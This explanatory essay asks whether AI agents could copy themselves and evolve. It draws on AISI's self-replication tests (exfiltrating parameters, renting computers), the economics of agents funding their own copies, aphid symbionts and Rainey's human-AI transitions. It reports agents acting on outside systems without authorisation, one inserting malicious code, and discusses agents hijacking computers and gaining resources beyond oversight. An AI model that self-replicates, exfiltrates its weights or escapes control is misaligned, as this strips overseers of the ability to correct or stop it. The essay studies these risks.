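An agent that cannot earn enough to pay for its own power and computers might still be able to copy itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on the separate skills this would require. *RepliBench*, its set of 86 tasks, covers obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters out of the system that holds them, installing them on another computer, and staying there for a long time. The five leading models tested first posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they could already do many of the steps involved. They could start copies on rented computers and steal parameters from systems with simple security. They had difficulty passing the identity checks that banks and similar businesses require, and setting up copies that would keep running.

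Models have since improved quickly. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

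AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes these tests as simplified self-replication tasks, and AISI does not claim that a model which passed every part could complete the whole process. A 60 per cent success rate on the tests therefore does not mean a 60 per cent chance of replicating. If replication took four independent steps and an agent had a 60 per cent chance at each, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent.

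Retries could make a large difference. With three attempts at each step, the agent would have a 94 per cent chance of completing any one step and a 77 per cent chance of completing all four. But these figures assume that failure has no consequences. A failed identity check may close an account, and a clumsy attempt to copy parameters may alert the people guarding them. The tests are therefore better evidence of what a model cannot yet do than of when one will replicate outside a laboratory.

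*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AI agents in several tests in 2026 acted on outside systems without authorisation, including one that tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. But gaining access to a computer is easier than keeping it. An agent that runs on a hijacked computer pays no rent, but it has to move whenever the owner notices. An agent that pays its bills gives a cloud company much less reason to investigate.

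### A budget for copies

Suppose an agent rents a computer for $20 a day and earns $30 a day from customers. It saves $10 a day, so if a copy costs $100 to set up, the agent can fund one every ten days. If it earns only $15 a day, it loses $5 a day, and savings of $100 will last 20 days.

If there are enough customers for each copy to earn as much as the original and fund copies of its own, the number of agents doubles every ten days, and one agent becomes 1,024 after 100 days. But suppose the agents can find only $3,000 of work a day between them and share it equally. Once there are 150 agents, each earns $20 a day, which just covers its running costs, so none can afford a copy.

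Suppose one of the 150 agents has a design that costs only $15 a day to run. It still saves $5 a day, enough to copy itself every 20 days. As its descendants multiply, they take work from the others, and every agent's earnings fall below $20 a day. Agents with the original design can no longer pay their rent and die out, leaving 200 agents with the cheaper design, each earning $15 a day.

These agents would meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They would differ in how much they earn and spend, their copies would inherit the differences, and the money left over would determine how many copies each could make. A model does not need to earn money if its developers supply its power and computers. But if agents had to pay for their own copies, natural selection would favour those that earned the most after costs, much as it favours animals that are good at finding food.

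Small differences in earnings would have large effects because an agent can save only what is left after running costs. An agent that earns $32 a day instead of $30 takes in about 7 per cent more but saves 20 per cent more. With plenty of customers, its line would reach 4,096 agents after 100 days, four times as many as the line of an agent that earns $30.

Selection for earning might also weaken traits their makers wanted. Anthropic suspects that many of its AI shopkeeper's problems came from training it to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. According to etailment, Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, approves of Luna's friendliness towards its staff but points to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. Agents that depended on their earnings could therefore become less kind over many rounds of copying, unless customers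 avoided the ruthless ones or the law made ruthlessness unprofitable.

So far, the shopkeeping agents have survived more because they interest people than because they earn money. Andon Market has lost money from the start, but its founders keep it open to learn what an AI manager can and cannot do. Anthropic's shop expanded to New York and London because employees there felt left out, although at the time it could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular goods.

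Owners who need an income will be less patient with losses. Andon Labs has begun to offer other organisations the software behind its businesses, which includes access to banking, email and phones, although Slashdot describes it as a research preview with a waiting list. A shopkeeper who used it would have good reason to drop an agent that lost money. People would still choose which agents to keep, but mainly by how much the agents earned.

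In its account of the first trial, Anthropic wrote that, in the longer term, more capable AI systems may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight, and that one able to improve itself and earn money unaided would be "a striking new actor" in economic and political life. The trials show which costs such a system would have to cover, of which running the model is only one, but they do not show that such a system is close.

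### Bacteria that live in aphids

An organism that others feed still evolves. Aphids live on plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids, the building blocks of protein, and aphids cannot make enough of these themselves. Bacteria called *Buchnera* live inside the aphids' cells, where they make these amino acids and get food and shelter in return. Aphid mothers pass the bacteria to their young, and the partnership is more than 100 million years old.

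*Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, has only about 600 genes, whereas *E. coli*, a relative that can live on its own, has more than 4,000. Many of the missing genes would have helped it cope with the outside world or make things that the aphid now provides. Once the bacteria lived inside an aphid, mutations that broke such genes did little harm, so selection no longer removed those mutations. Over time the genes disappeared, and *Buchnera* can no longer survive without its host.

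Selection still acts on the genes that remain, favoring bacteria that help their aphid reproduce. If an aphid's bacteria stopped making amino acids, the aphid would grow badly and leave few young, so its bacteria would leave few descendants too. In pea aphids, the loss of a single letter of DNA from their *Buchnera* bacteria leaves the insects almost unable to reproduce if they are exposed to heat when young. In steady cool weather, the same mutation lets them reproduce faster.

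An AI model in a data centre does not have to find its own electricity, because its makers supply it. Selection still acts on such models, but it favours those that are useful to the people who pay rather than those that could obtain power themselves.

The comparison is weaker on how long dependence lasts. *Buchnera* is unlikely ever to regain the thousands of genes it lost. A model never had the abilities needed to support itself, but it could acquire many of them quickly, because developers want models that can manage servers, handle payments and deal with suppliers. These skills would also help an agent trying to run without a company. AISI's results suggest how fast models can acquire them. A model's dependence on people for physical work, such as repairing pumps and making chips, will probably last much longer.

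### Humans and AI in one lineage

People and AI could also come to depend on each other. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether they could become so closely linked that they reproduce as a unit. Evolution has produced such units before, as when single cells gave rise to animals, whose cells now depend on the whole body to reproduce. Biologists call this a major transition in individuality. Most discussions of these transitions concern separate lineages that join together, but Rainey suggests that a lineage could also produce the new part itself, which he calls an autogenic transition.

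A lineage can give rise to a new one from within, as some cancers have done. A tumour that spreads between dogs and another that spreads between Tasmanian devils each began in the cells of a single animal. The cells escaped that animal's control and now evolve as independent lineages, although they still harm the animals they infect and have not joined with them.

Rainey describes three ways in which AI might become involved in human evolution:

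- Long-lasting AI systems that do not reproduce could influence which people have more children. This would change human evolution, but humans and AI would not form a new individual, because the combination would not reproduce.
- AI systems that copy themselves could form partnerships with people, as separate organisms have often done.
- Each child could receive an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. Pairs of people and AI would then vary, and children would inherit both halves of the pair.

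He considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. It would require only a reliable rule for passing the systems on, with no change to human genes. He notes that parents already hand down devices, accounts and settings.

But the rule would have to be very reliable. An AI system passed from parent to child would be decades old by the time the child had children, and most people would rather have a new one. If half of each generation replaced the system they inherited, only about 3 per cent of family lines would still have a descendant of the original AI after five generations. Selection could hardly shape such pairs over the long periods that other transitions have taken, unless laws or institutions stopped people from switching. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey sets out how we might recognise such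 a transition and does not predict that it will happen.

Businesses could provide a faster route. Companies compete and vary, but they do not usually have offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests this could change if a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in an AI system that could be copied to a new place and recruit new people there. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and staff that reproduced most reliably, and people would keep their jobs insofar as they followed the system's routines.

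The AI-run shops faintly resemble this. In both San Francisco and Stockholm, an agent from the same company took charge of a business and recruited local staff. But people decided to open both businesses, the staff can ignore the agent's instructions, and neither business earns enough to open another. Rainey's businesses would need enough profit to open a new branch, and AI systems that supplied most of what made it resemble the old one.

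Rainey also warns that the lineage that starts such a partnership may not end up in control. The complex cells of animals and plants arose when two kinds of microbe joined. One gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of an animal cell's energy but has lost most of its own genes. Rainey suggests that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position in a human-AI partnership.

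The mitochondrion's history also shows that supplying a cell's energy does not guarantee control over the cell. The mitochondrion cannot leave or withhold energy, because the nucleus now holds most of the genes it needs. People can still stop supplying AI with electricity, chips and money, but only as long as they can manage without it. If a company depended on a model to pay its staff and order its stock, its managers might hesitate to switch the model off even when they had good reason to.
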